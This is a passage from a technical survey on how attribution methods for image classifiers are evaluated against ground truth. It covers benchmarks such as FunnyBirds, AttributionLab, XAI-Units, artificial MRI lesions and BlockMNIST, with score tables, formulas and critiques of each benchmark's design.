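In a later comparison from 2023, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues put the same kinds of shapes on textured backgrounds and tested 13 methods with their default settings. All images in the first dataset share a background of straight lines, and all images in the second share a wood texture. The third dataset uses backgrounds from 5,640 textures. They trained the same network separately on each dataset and report nearly perfect predictions.

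They measured the earth mover's distance, where 0 is best, and the overlap between the map and the ground truth. The map and the ground truth each sum to 1, and the overlap is the sum of the smaller of their two values at each pixel, so a perfect map scores 1. The table gives means for some of the methods. DeepLIFT propagates differences from a baseline back through the network, and RISE averages random masks, weighting each by the model's output for the masked image.

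| Method | Distance, lines | Distance, varied textures | Overlap, lines | Overlap, varied textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.035 | 0.019 | 0.060 | 0.245 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.099 | 0.202 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.064 | 0.030 | 0.077 | 0.144 |
| Gradient | 0.074 | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.119 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.075 | 0.032 | 0.048 | 0.143 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.225 | 0.256 | 0.084 | 0.038 |
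| SmoothGrad | 0.270 | 0.249 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.442 | 0.281 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| LIME | 0.460 | 0.394 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| RISE | 0.913 | 0.302 | 0.031 | 0.039 |

Except for SmoothGrad, methods that pass the output back to the pixels had the smallest distances on all three datasets. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues think that SmoothGrad's added noise and the masks of LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE produce images unlike the training data. RISE did much better with varied textures, perhaps because the network had learned to ignore the background and was less affected by masking. LIME, which had matched the ground truth closely when it could hide whole shapes, was now among the worst.

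The comparison is weak evidence of whether the methods reproduce the weights. In the example with the circle and the square, a map that wrongly gives each shape half of the attribution, spread evenly over its pixels, overlaps with the correct 0.75 and 0.25 by $0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75$, which is three times the best overlap in the table. The low scores must therefore come mainly from attribution that falls outside the shapes or is spread unevenly within them. A direct test would add up the attribution on each shape and compare the totals with the weights.

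### When the labels don't determine the weights

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that a network that has learned the function correctly must also have learned the weight of each pattern. Their own classification rule is a counterexample. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ as the numbers of shapes of two kinds, the label is 1 if

$$n_1 - 0.5\,n_2 \ge 0$$

and 0 otherwise. No image contains more than two shapes of a kind, so the label is 0 only if the first kind is absent and the second is present. A weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5 would give every image the same label. A network can classify all the images correctly by checking which kinds are present, without counting anything, and nothing in the labels could teach it the ratio between the weights.

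The frames task restricts the network more, because the areas vary and the two totals are close in many images. One example has 342 pixels in circular frames and 255 in square ones. A network that gave square-frame pixels 1.5 times the weight would count 382.5 for the squares and get the wrong answer. But a network could still estimate a frame's area from its width, and then it wouldn't need every pixel that the ground truth marks.

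Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, make the general objection that equally accurate networks can use different information. They demonstrate this with a training set of two images. One has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left, and the other has a round shape in the centre and another near the lower right. The trained network classified both images correctly, even when given only the shapes near the edge. Its accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing, when it was given only the central shapes.

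Each shape near the edge had its own fixed place, so the network may have learned to use location as a cue. Random placement would have removed this shortcut. The demonstration therefore proves that a network can ignore part of the designed evidence, but it does not measure how often this happens when the shapes' positions vary.

Researchers still assume that a trained network follows the rule behind its data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), for example, scores explanations of networks trained on tabular data against the exact weights of that rule.

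### Setting the network's weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by designing the network as well as the images. In their main task, each image contains four patches of different colours on a dark grey background. The patches are non-overlapping triangles, squares or circles of random size and position. Each pixel in a patch has a 50% chance of having the patch's colour and otherwise has the background colour. The network has to output the colour with the most pixels.

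Its first part recognises colours. ReLU, a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with 0, is enough to test whether a whole number $x$ equals $N$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

$$I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

The first function is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise, so the second is 1 only if $x = N$. A pixel has three colour values, $r$, $g$ and $b$. To recognise a colour with the values $R$, $G$ and $B$, the network computes

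$$C(r,g,b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

For the orange (255, 127, 0), a matching pixel gives $1+1+1-2 = 1$. A pixel of (255, 127, 10) gives $1+1+0-2 = 0$, even though it looks almost the same. Convolutional layers then add up the matching pixels of each colour, and softmax turns the four totals into probabilities. Every coloured pixel adds exactly 1 to its colour's total, so the network can't identify a patch by its corners or skip some of its pixels.

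Zhang and colleagues give pixels of the winning colour a ground truth of +1, those of the other three colours −1 and the background 0. The −1 has the correct sign, but its size is not always correct. If the colours' totals are 100, 98 and 50, with the fourth lower still, the winning colour has a probability of 0.88. One more pixel of the second colour lowers this probability noticeably, while one more pixel of the third has practically no effect. Neither changes the winning colour's total before softmax. Even when every weight in the network is known, the builder has to decide which output the map should explain and what counts as importance.

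Zhang and colleagues also programmed the network to respond unpredictably to colours that are neither targets nor background, as trained networks may do with unfamiliar images, which matters for methods that replace pixels. They call a method unfaithful if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is below 0.5. Integrated Gradients and the occlusion method both failed with a black baseline but passed with the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), which is hard to tell from black by eye. Whether LIME passed depended on the algorithm that divided the image into segments.

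Deep SHAP passed when the sign didn't matter but failed when positive and negative pixels had to be separated, which it had done better in the frames task. The two results are hard to compare because Zhang and colleagues used the black baseline for Deep SHAP, which triggers unpredictable responses from the network. In a second task, with a network that counts white pixels, Guided Backpropagation also marked black pixels inside the patches. So it may not be able to pick out the relevant pixels within a shape, even though it ranked first on the textured backgrounds.

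The designed network also allowed tests of evaluation methods that alter an image and measure the output. One such method, insertion, adds pixels to a blank image according to their attribution scores. Its ranking of eight attribution methods had a correlation of 0.02 with the ground-truth ranking, and 0.42 when the network had no unpredictable responses. The unpredictable responses may not explain all of this difference, because the ground truth included only the positive pixels in the first comparison and all the coloured pixels in the second.

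Zhang and colleagues present their test as a way to reject methods. A method that fails on a simple network may also fail on others, but passing doesn't prove that it works on trained networks.

### Handcrafted and trained networks side by side

*XAI-Units* tests the same methods on a handcrafted and a trained network for the same rule. The handcrafted networks all process tabular data rather than images, so the position of an element does not matter. Most of these tests give an exact expected score for every input and measure the mean squared error, which penalises errors in size as well as sign.

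With a simple weighted sum, nearly every method had no measurable error on the handcrafted network and an error of at most 0.006 on the trained one. With a rule in which some inputs cancel the effect of others, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the handcrafted network but only 0.060 on the trained one, while Shapley values approximated by sampling had errors of 0.055 and 0.068. The handcrafted network reduces the gradients to zero when two inputs cancel, and *XAI-Units* suggests that the trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons. The two networks also don't compute exactly the same function, because the trained one only approximates the rule. A ranking of methods on a handcrafted network may therefore not hold for a trained one.

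One rule tests inputs for which a value of 0 is informative, such as a heart rate of 0. Gradient × input had an error of 11.9 on the handcrafted network, whereas Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had none. The shifted frames pose the same problem, but here the attributions can be compared with an exact answer. Exact answers also exposed an error in a widely used software library, which had made DeepLIFT do very badly on a rule where some inputs have no effect. With the correct calculation, DeepLIFT's error fell to zero.

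For images, *XAI-Units* uses trained networks and a mask. It puts geometric shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, and the user can fix or randomise their position, size, rotation and colour. When the backgrounds didn't predict the class, about 95% of the attribution for a convolutional network fell on the shape, compared with about 70% for a vision transformer. When certain backgrounds often came with certain shapes, the figure for the convolutional network dropped to about 50%. The drop is probably correct, since the network had learned to use the background. The lower figure for the transformer is harder to interpret. The transformer may use the background because it can combine distant parts of an image, or the maps may be less accurate for this kind of network, and comparing the maps with the mask doesn't show which explanation is right.

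## Elements placed where the object allows: bird parts and brain lesions

Some benchmarks place elements only where the surrounding object allows, such as a beak on a bird's head or a lesion inside a brain. The positions still vary from image to image within these limits, whereas a white box on a black canvas can go anywhere. The best-known of these benchmarks uses bird parts. It also lets a tester find out what a trained network uses by removing one part of the bird and recording how much the output changes.

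### Birds assembled from parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images of invented bird species. Every bird starts as the same neutral body, to which the program attaches a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. With 4 beaks, 6 pairs of wings, 4 pairs of feet, 3 kinds of eyes and 9 tails, there are 4·6·4·3·9 = 2,592 combinations. Hesse and colleagues drew 50 of these at random as the classes.

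The program also varies the viewpoint, lighting and background objects. The tail can therefore appear on the left or right of the image, but it is always at the rear of the bird. Hesse and colleagues also tried textured parts and real photographs as backgrounds, but the networks learned to ignore these additions and the results hardly changed.

### Measuring importance by removal

Let $f(x)$ be the network's raw score for a class, before softmax. The importance of part $j$ is the drop in this score when the part is missing:

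$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ without part } j)$$

The renderer draws the same scene again without the part, revealing whatever was behind it. The formula doesn't refer to coordinates, so it measures what the network uses wherever the part lies. The tester needs the part's position only to add up a map's attribution inside the part's outline.

Here is a bird with invented numbers. Its full score is 12.

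| Part | Score without it | Importance $g_j$ | Attribution on the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 4 | 8 | 30 |
| Wings | 7 | 5 | 35 |
| Eyes | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Beak | 11 | 1 | 15 |
| Feet | 11.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

The map's ranking swaps the tail with the wings and the eyes with the beak, so the rank correlation $\rho$ between the last two columns is 0.8. Hesse and colleagues rescale $\rho$ to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\rho$, which is 0.9 here and would be 0.5 if there were no correlation. They average this rescaled value over the test images to measure correctness.

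Hesse and colleagues include birds with missing parts in the training set, so that removing a part doesn't produce a kind of image the network has never seen. If the remaining parts fit several classes, the training target assigns those classes equal probability. However, the test applies only to networks trained this way, and this training rewards them for classifying birds without relying on any particular part.

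Importances measured by removing parts describe the network's output rather than the label, so they are valid even if the network misidentifies the bird. This is an advantage over other benchmarks, which rely on an argument from the network's accuracy.

### How the methods scored

The other two scores, besides correctness, are completeness and contrastivity. Completeness measures how well the map identifies the important parts. Removing those parts should change the predicted class, keeping only them should preserve it, and they should not include irrelevant parts. Contrastivity tests whether the map changes with the class it explains. Suppose a bird shares its tail and feet with class A and its beak and eyes with class B. The map for A should then put more attribution on the tail and feet, and less on the beak and eyes, than the map for B does.

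Hesse and colleagues evaluated 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The table gives the average of the three scores for the methods they applied to all three standard networks, the last of which is a vision transformer.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
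| Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Gradient × input | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

LIME's averages are misleadingly low. It is about as complete as Integrated Gradients, but the version tested doesn't rank the parts meaningfully. The order of the other methods depends on the network. RISE is slightly behind gradient × input on ResNet-50 but well ahead of it on VGG16. Taking absolute values made Integrated Gradients slightly more complete but less contrastive, probably because negative scores help identify regions that don't belong to the class.

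BagNet had the highest average, 0.90. It adds up evidence from small patches of the image, so it suits a map that does the same. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers came second. All the methods were weakest on correctness. They tended to find the important areas but not their relative importance, and Hesse and colleagues suggest that an attribution map may be too crude a description of the network.

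Researchers still use the benchmark. *SIC* (2025), which proposes a similarity-based classifier with built-in explanations, reports a correctness of 0.72 for its own network and 0.76 for BagNet. By the formula above, 0.76 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.52. ProtoPNet, which compares patches of an image with learned examples, scored 0.24. That corresponds to a correlation of −0.52, which means it tended to rank the parts in the wrong order. Hesse and colleagues had found that 26.3% of the patches ProtoPNet picked out touched no part of the bird.

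*ConEx* (2026) and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) also apply the protocol, and the second describes two details that affect the scores. The tester tries values from 0.01 to 0.50 for the share of attribution that makes a part count as important and keeps the one with the best balance, so the completeness scores are best-case scores. The tester also widens each part's outline with a 5×5-pixel window to include its edges. This adds two pixels on each side, which quadruples the area of a 4×4-pixel part but enlarges a 40×40-pixel part by only 21%, so a blurred map gains more on a small part such as an eye than on a large one such as a wing.

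On FunnyBirds, a fixed ranking of the parts can score well even though an input-independent map may not. The tail has nine designs and the eyes only three, so the tail usually gives more information about the class. If networks rely on it accordingly, a method that ranks the tail first and the eyes last in every image will get a good correctness score without examining the image. Averaging $g_j$ for each part over the training images would give such a ranking, and evaluating it would show how well a fixed ranking can score.

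### When two parts carry the same evidence

Removing one part at a time can mislead when the network combines parts. In an invented example, two networks score an image of a bird with a red tail and a hooked beak. The first gives a class a score of 10 if either part is present, and the second only if both are. Otherwise, the score is 0.

| | Drop without the tail | Drop without the beak | Drop without both | Shapley value of each |
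|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Both parts are needed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The removal measure gives the first network's parts no importance, although the network can't recognise the class without them. It gives the second network's parts a total importance of 20, twice the score of 10 being explained. Shapley values divide the 10 equally among the parts in both cases. A map that also divided it equally would lose points for completeness on the first network, because the benchmark treats a part as irrelevant if removing it lowers the score by less than 5%.

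Bird parts in FunnyBirds are often redundant, because in most classes any four of the five are enough to identify the bird. Only three other combinations differ from a given bird in the beak alone, so the chance that one of them is among the other 49 classes is about 6%. For the tail, which has eight alternatives, the chance is about 14%. For these redundant classes, an ideal network would still give the right class a probability near 1 after any single removal, and every $g_j$ computed from probabilities would be close to 0. Raw scores can still fall, and the ranking of the parts depends on these drops.

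Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified model, in which each part acts individually, may not hold for the real network. They argue that most attribution maps rely on the same simplification. One of their completeness checks does allow for redundancy. It lists the sets of parts that are sufficient to identify the class and compares the map with the set it matches best, so a map can get a full score by matching any one of them.

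Another gap, according to *DECAF* (You, 2026), is that the difference between two complete images shows only a net effect. A part might raise the score while the image is half visible and lower it later, which the final difference would not show. DECAF therefore reveals an image and its altered copy step by step and records whether their scores differ in the same direction as at the end. The paper reports that DECAF outperforms the general-purpose attribution methods tested on FunnyBirds. However, it may have an advantage there because its last step measures the difference between an image and an altered copy, the same kind of quantity that the benchmark uses as its ground truth.

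### Silhouettes of the same birds

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended ground truth by removal to black-and-white images, time series and tables. For the images, they merged the outlines of each bird's parts into a white silhouette on a black background. Without colour, some of the 50 classes looked identical, so they kept 47. The dataset has 47,470 images of 256×256 pixels, 470 of them for validation. They reused the convolutional layers of a ResNet-50 trained on photographs and trained only a new classifier on top, and the network reached an F1 score of 0.89.

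The study compared the maps with the removal scores pixel by pixel, using three measures. Similarity is the overlap measure from the 2023 comparison on textured backgrounds. The area under the curve is the probability that a relevant pixel ranks above a randomly drawn one. The divergence is high when a map gives little weight to important pixels.

| Method | Similarity | Area under the curve | Divergence (lower is better) |
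|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

LIME is worst on the first measure and best on the other two. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute its high area to the segmentation algorithm that LIME and Kernel SHAP use. On a white shape against black, this algorithm separates the bird from the background before the network is used, and neither method then gives the right importance to the individual parts.

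Their explanation for the low areas, that this measure penalises gradient methods for a bias towards the centre, is less convincing. If the randomly drawn pixels come from the whole image and the bird stands near the middle, that bias should raise the area.

The average similarity scores are also unrepresentative of most individual images. For Integrated Gradients, the standard deviation is 0.430, close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with this mean, so most images must have scored near 0 or 1. The standard deviation of 1.210 reported for Kernel SHAP is impossible on this scale and is probably a copying error, because the same number appears beside the method's divergence.

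The ground truth gives every pixel of a part the part's full importance, so large parts dominate the map, just as a large square could outweigh a more important small circle in the datasets with weighted shapes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also define removing a part as setting its pixels to black, whereas the original renderer reveals what lies behind it. An eye in the middle of a white head is invisible in the silhouette, but removing it by this definition leaves a black hole in the head.

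Their tabular data show how much the kind of removal can favour one method. Each input has 100 steps between 0 and 1, and the intervention lowers it by one step. The change in output after such a small step is nearly proportional to the derivative, so the gradient should match this ground truth almost by definition. Its similarity to the ground truth was 0.980, compared with 0.642 for Integrated Gradients and 0.560 for LIME. Removing a whole wing is a much larger change, and the gradient had no such lead in that test.

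### Lesions on noise and on brain scans

Researchers can draw artificial lesions on medical scans of healthy people. *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types* (Budding, Eitel and colleagues, 2021) uses two backgrounds of 140×192 pixels: brain slices from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), and Perlin noise, a smooth, cloud-like random texture cut to the outline of a brain. Images in one class have no lesions, and the rest have two faint circular lesions, each 10 pixels across, which the program places inside the brain but only in the top half of the image. The lesions are identical on both backgrounds.

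The networks classified 98.3% of the noise images and 94.2% of the MRI images correctly, on average over three training runs. Budding and colleagues then compared eight attribution methods on 200 images with lesions. The maps varied strongly with the background:

- The plain gradient did relatively well on both, and its maps were clearer on MRI.
- The basic version of layer-wise relevance propagation did well on MRI but less well on noise.
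- PatternNet, a relative of PatternAttribution, did better on noise.
- Guided Backpropagation, Deconvnet and PatternNet largely reproduced the background instead of isolating the lesions.

Some methods marked lesions on images that had none, mostly on MRI. The scores don't include these errors, because an image without a lesion has no mask.

Budding and colleagues conclude that the background affects the quality of the maps, because they kept everything else the same. But they trained a separate network for each background, and the two networks may detect lesions differently. Some of the variation between the maps could therefore correctly reflect differences between the networks.

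They also warn that one of their measures, again an area under the curve, is high for almost all the methods, which they attribute to the small number of lesion pixels. A rough calculation shows that the restricted positions contribute too. Suppose the upper half of the brain, where lesions may occur, fills 30% of the image, and a map highlights exactly this region in every image. Every lesion pixel lies inside the region, and 70% of the other pixels lie outside it. Counting ties as half, the area under the curve is 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85. Yet the two lesions cover only about 157 of the roughly 8,060 highlighted pixels, so the map's relevance mass accuracy is only 0.02.

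### Two shapes of lesion

Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, put lesions in both classes and let their shape decide the label. Each 270×270-pixel slice contains three to five lesions at random places within the brain, without overlap. All of them are compact in one class and irregular in the other. For a lesion of area $A$ and perimeter $p$, compactness is

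$$c = \frac{4\pi A}{p^2}$$

A circle has a compactness of 1. Compact lesions must score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4, which is the value for a rectangle about 5.7 times as long as it is wide. Lesion positions follow the same rule in both classes, so location does not indicate the class.

Oliveira and colleagues started from two versions of the network VGG-16, one trained to classify ordinary photographs and the other to tell female from male brains on MRI slices. They then retrained each on the lesions, varying how many layers could change. All the networks except those with the fewest retrained layers exceeded 90% accuracy. Among networks of similar accuracy, those first trained on brain scans produced maps with consistently better rank accuracy.

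Scores varied widely from image to image, even though the comparison was limited to 2,371 images that every network classified correctly. The maps usually found some of the lesions but not all. Oliveira and colleagues treat this variation as a warning against trusting an individual map. But it may partly reflect redundancy, because every lesion in a slice has the same kind of shape and one is enough to determine the class. If a network relies on only one of four equally large lesions, a faithful map may get a rank accuracy of only 0.25. Removing the lesions one at a time and then in groups would show how many the network uses.

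Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the two shapes has no medical meaning. They chose it because classifying brains as healthy or diseased would leave the healthy images without a mask. The dataset is still in use, for instance in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025). Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2025) offer another customisable medical dataset in *FunnyNodules*, but caution that such tests can't replace studies with people to assess clinical relevance.

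### Generating lesions at chosen places

Wilming, Ozseker and colleagues (2026), in *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images*, replace the drawn lesions with generated ones. Their method from July 2026, LLIFT, takes a healthy slice and a mask chosen by the user, and changes only the pixels inside the mask. With $m$ equal to 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, $x$ the healthy slice and $\tilde{x}$ the generator's output, the new image is

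$$(1-m)\,x + m\,\tilde{x}$$

The first of two versions is a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. It is trained on images labelled only as healthy or lesioned, with square masks at random locations. The second version adapts Stable Diffusion, an image generator. During training, it receives lesion masks from other images so that it learns what lesions look like rather than where they occur. To make new images, it draws one to four boxes at random within the brain.

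Wilming and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images. Lower values mean more similar sets. Image sizes differ between columns, so values can't be compared across them.

| Comparison | Adversarial version | Diffusion version |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy images and the dataset's lesioned images | 41.75 | 5.84 |
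| Generated images and the dataset's lesioned images | 41.69 | 7.61 |
| Generated images and healthy images | not measured | 4.78 |

By this measure, the generated images are no closer to lesioned ones than healthy images are, and those from the diffusion version are slightly further away. Wilming and colleagues attribute this to the unchanged background, which dominates the distance because the edited region is small. That is plausible, but it means this distance can't measure whether the lesions are realistic. On inspection, many lesions blended in well, while others were faint or looked like missing tissue.

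Both versions were trained on real scans with artificial lesions from Oliveira and colleagues, so they imitate artificial lesions rather than real disease. Wilming and colleagues say the next step is to train on clinical lesions. They have not yet tested attribution methods on the images.

The mask for such a test would be the box, which is larger than the lesion, so a map that marks exactly the lesion could get a low rank accuracy. A classifier might also recognise traces left by the generator inside the box instead of the lesion, and a map of those traces could score just as well. Regenerating patches of healthy tissue in the healthy images would stop the classifier from using such traces to tell the images apart.

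### What realistic positions add and cost

Real lesions occur more often in some parts of the brain than in others. A benchmark that copies this distribution tests attribution maps on the cases doctors mostly see, and on networks trained on such cases. However, the probability that a lesion covers a given pixel then varies strongly across the image, so a map biased towards common sites scores higher.

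Suppose the brain has ten zones of equal size and each image has one lesion that fills one zone. If all zones are equally likely, the best map that ignores the image has an expected mass accuracy of 0.10. If 60% of the lesions occur in one zone, a map that always highlights that zone scores 0.60 on average. A method that scores 0.65 would be barely better than this fixed map, though its score would look respectable. The method would also be least reliable for lesions in unusual zones, where a doctor may most need help.

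The tester can keep the realistic images and remove this gain by averaging the scores within each zone, then averaging the ten results equally. The fixed map scores 1 in its own zone and 0 in the other nine, so its average returns to 0.10. The correction is imperfect because the network has seen few lesions in the rare zones and may be worse at recognising them, so a low score there can come from the network as well as from the map.

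The benchmarks with artificial lesions avoid most of this problem by giving up realistic positions. Oliveira and colleagues and the diffusion version of LLIFT place lesions at random within the brain. Budding and colleagues restrict them to the top half for design reasons, not medical ones. LLIFT lets the user choose the mask, so one copy of a scan could have a lesion at a common site and another copy could have one at a rare site.

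*Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2024) describes a small test of this kind on a network that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions. Inserting a synthetic lesion into healthy white matter raised the network's output there above 0.3, enough for it to outline the lesion, and the attribution map resembled those for real lesions. Repeating the test at sites where lesions are rare would show whether the network still responds there. A faithful map should highlight the lesion only at sites where the network responds.

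## The same signal fixed and moved: BlockMNIST

Benchmarks with fixed elements also differ from those with moving ones in their shapes, backgrounds and networks, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of position. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) came closer to isolating it in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* They built one version of a dataset in which a digit can appear in either of two places and another in which it always appears in the same place, then computed attribution maps for networks trained on each.

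Each BlockMNIST image consists of two 28×28-pixel blocks stacked in random order. The signal block contains a 0 or 1 from MNIST, which determines the class, and the uninformative null block contains a square with lines across it. This design imitates two properties of photographs: objects appear in different parts of the frame, and they share simple patterns such as edges with their surroundings. In the second version, BlockMNIST-Top, the digit is always on top.

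Shah and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional ResNet18. Both reached 99.99% test accuracy on BlockMNIST. Setting the whole null block to zero left the predicted class unchanged in almost every image, so the networks evidently didn't need the null pattern to classify the digits. Yet their input gradients highlighted both blocks. For the networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

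Shah and colleagues call the first result feature leakage. The map for one image highlights both where the digit is and where it appears in other images. They found the same pattern with the digits 2 and 4, with 3 and 7, and with all ten digits. They also tested whether poor gradients could be left over from a network's random starting weights, using four standard image datasets. The gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before it and uncorrelated with them, so the starting weights are an unlikely cause.

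Half of the BlockMNIST images have the digit on top, in the same design as BlockMNIST-Top. On these images, a network trained with the digit in both positions highlights both blocks, while a network trained with the digit only on top highlights only the upper block. The difference between the maps therefore comes from where the digit appeared in the training images.

Another test confirms that the two versions produce different networks. When Shah and colleagues tested the networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top on images with the digit at the bottom, accuracy fell from 100% to about 55%, barely above chance. The digits are close to the edge of the image, and a ResNet can use the edge to detect a digit's position, although people often expect a convolutional network to recognise a pattern wherever it lies. A network that hardly responds to a digit in the lower block should have a small gradient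 there.

| Digit's position in training | Digit's position in the test image | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top or bottom | Top | The gradient highlights both blocks |
| Top or bottom | Bottom | The gradient highlights both blocks |
| Top | Top | The gradient highlights the digit |
| Top | Bottom | The network is right about 55% of the time |

### How much of the map leaks

To put a number on leakage, Shah and colleagues ranked the pixels of each image by the size of their gradient and took the top $k$ percent. With $T_k$ for these pixels and $N$ for the null block, the leakage in one image is

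$$\frac{|T_k \cap N|}{|T_k|}$$

Shah and colleagues averaged this share over the test images for values of $k$ from 2.5% to 30%, which is about 39 to 470 of the 1,568 pixels in an image. A random ranking would put half of its top pixels in the null block.

Both the fully connected network and the ResNet18 leaked far more when trained on BlockMNIST than when trained on BlockMNIST-Top. But the ResNet18's share stayed below one half at every $k$, so its gradient still favoured the digit's block on average. Over many images, a user would usually find more of the highest scores around the digit than in the other block, although a single map could be misleading.

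Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion also leaked. With one exception, these five methods highlighted both blocks when the digit could move and only the digit when it was always on top. The exception was layer-wise relevance propagation on the ResNet18, which also marked the null block of BlockMNIST-Top images and, on some BlockMNIST images, marked only the null block. Leakage doesn't explain the error on BlockMNIST-Top, because none of its training images had a digit in the lower block. Shah and colleagues compared the five methods by looking at the maps and didn't compute the leakage measure for them.

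Occlusion is a surprising member of this list because it directly measures the effect of covering part of the image, which should be zero for a null block that doesn't matter. But the earlier zeroing check recorded only whether the predicted class changed. An occlusion map would also show a drop in the winning score from 10 to 8, even though the class stayed the same. The zeroing check also removes the whole square, while Shah and colleagues used patches 5 or 10 pixels wide, which leave an incomplete square that the network has never seen.

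### Why the gradient is equal at every possible position

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the dataset, where an image is a row of $d$ numbers. One of the first $d/2$ numbers, chosen at random, is $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other. All the other numbers are 0, so the second half of the row never contains the signal. (In the general version, each number becomes a block of several pixels that contains a pattern or its negative, and every block has a small amount of noise.)

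The proof concerns a network with one hidden layer of infinitely many neurons. Chizat and Bach had shown earlier that if gradient descent converges on such a network, it converges to a max-margin classifier. Among all networks whose weights have the same total size, this is the one that gives the right class the largest lead on the image where that lead is smallest.

Let $s$ be the sum of the first $d/2$ numbers. Shah and colleagues show that one max-margin classifier needs only two kinds of neurons, and without noise its output is proportional to

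$$\text{ReLU}(1+s) - \text{ReLU}(1-s)$$

For any $s$ between $-1$ and $1$, this equals $2s$. The network determines the class by summing over all the places where the signal could be and checking the sign of the total, so it never has to locate the signal.

The gradient follows directly. Each of the first $d/2$ numbers enters the sum with the same weight, so the output has the same derivative with respect to each of them. The other numbers don't enter the sum, so their derivatives are zero. (At $s = \pm 1$, one of the neurons is just switching off. This affects the size of the gradient but not its equal division.)

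With $d = 10$, an image might be $(0, 0, -1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$. The gradient is equally large in positions 1 to 5 and zero in positions 6 to 10, so position 3, which contains the signal, has one fifth of the total gradient magnitude.

| $d$ | Possible positions of the signal | Share of the gradient on the actual position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 5 | 1/5 |
| 20 | 10 | 1/10 |

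With $d = 2$, the signal has a fixed position and receives the entire gradient, as in BlockMNIST-Top. The case $d = 4$, with two possible positions, is closest to BlockMNIST. A null block lies where a digit could have been, so it is more like the empty positions in the first half of the row than the second half, to which Shah and colleagues compare it.

A max-margin classifier adds the positions together because using the same two kinds of neurons for every position makes efficient use of its weights. For $d = 10$, the formulas in the proof give this network a lead of 0.20. A network with separate neurons for each position, which Shah and colleagues discuss in connection with adversarial training, has a lead of 0.03 with weights of the same size.

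The theorem guarantees only that some max-margin classifier has this gradient, so others might not. It also doesn't cover deep networks such as a ResNet18. Shah and colleagues therefore trained a network with 10,000 hidden neurons on the ten-number images. It classified all test images correctly, and its gradient was spread evenly over the five possible positions.

### What a linear model can and can't pass

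The input gradient of a linear model is its weights, so it is the same for every image. If the digit is always on top, the model can classify it using only the weights of the upper block. Weights on the null block don't help, because the pattern there doesn't depend on the class. The gradient then highlights the upper block in every image and passes the test, as would any other map that highlights this block regardless of the input.

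If the digit can move, the linear model needs weights in both blocks. Its gradient can't highlight the upper block in one image and the lower block in the next, so it can't show which block holds the digit. In the ten-number example, Shah and colleagues found that the gradients of linear models covered all five possible positions in every image.

On these images, the network in the theorem stays in the range where its output is $2s$, so it is in effect a linear model, and its gradient is the same for every image. It could have done better, because it has a hidden layer whose neurons can switch on and off depending on the image, which allows the gradient to change. A test with a fixed signal couldn't have revealed that the network acts as a linear model, because the gradient of a network that detects each position separately would look the same.

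### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for the small change to each training image that most raises the network's error, then trains the network on the altered image. Networks trained this way also reached 99.99% accuracy on BlockMNIST, but their gradients highlighted the digit and left the null block dark. Far fewer of the gradients' top-ranked pixels fell in the null block than with the standard networks. The other attribution methods improved in the same way, again except for layer-wise relevance propagation on the ResNet18.

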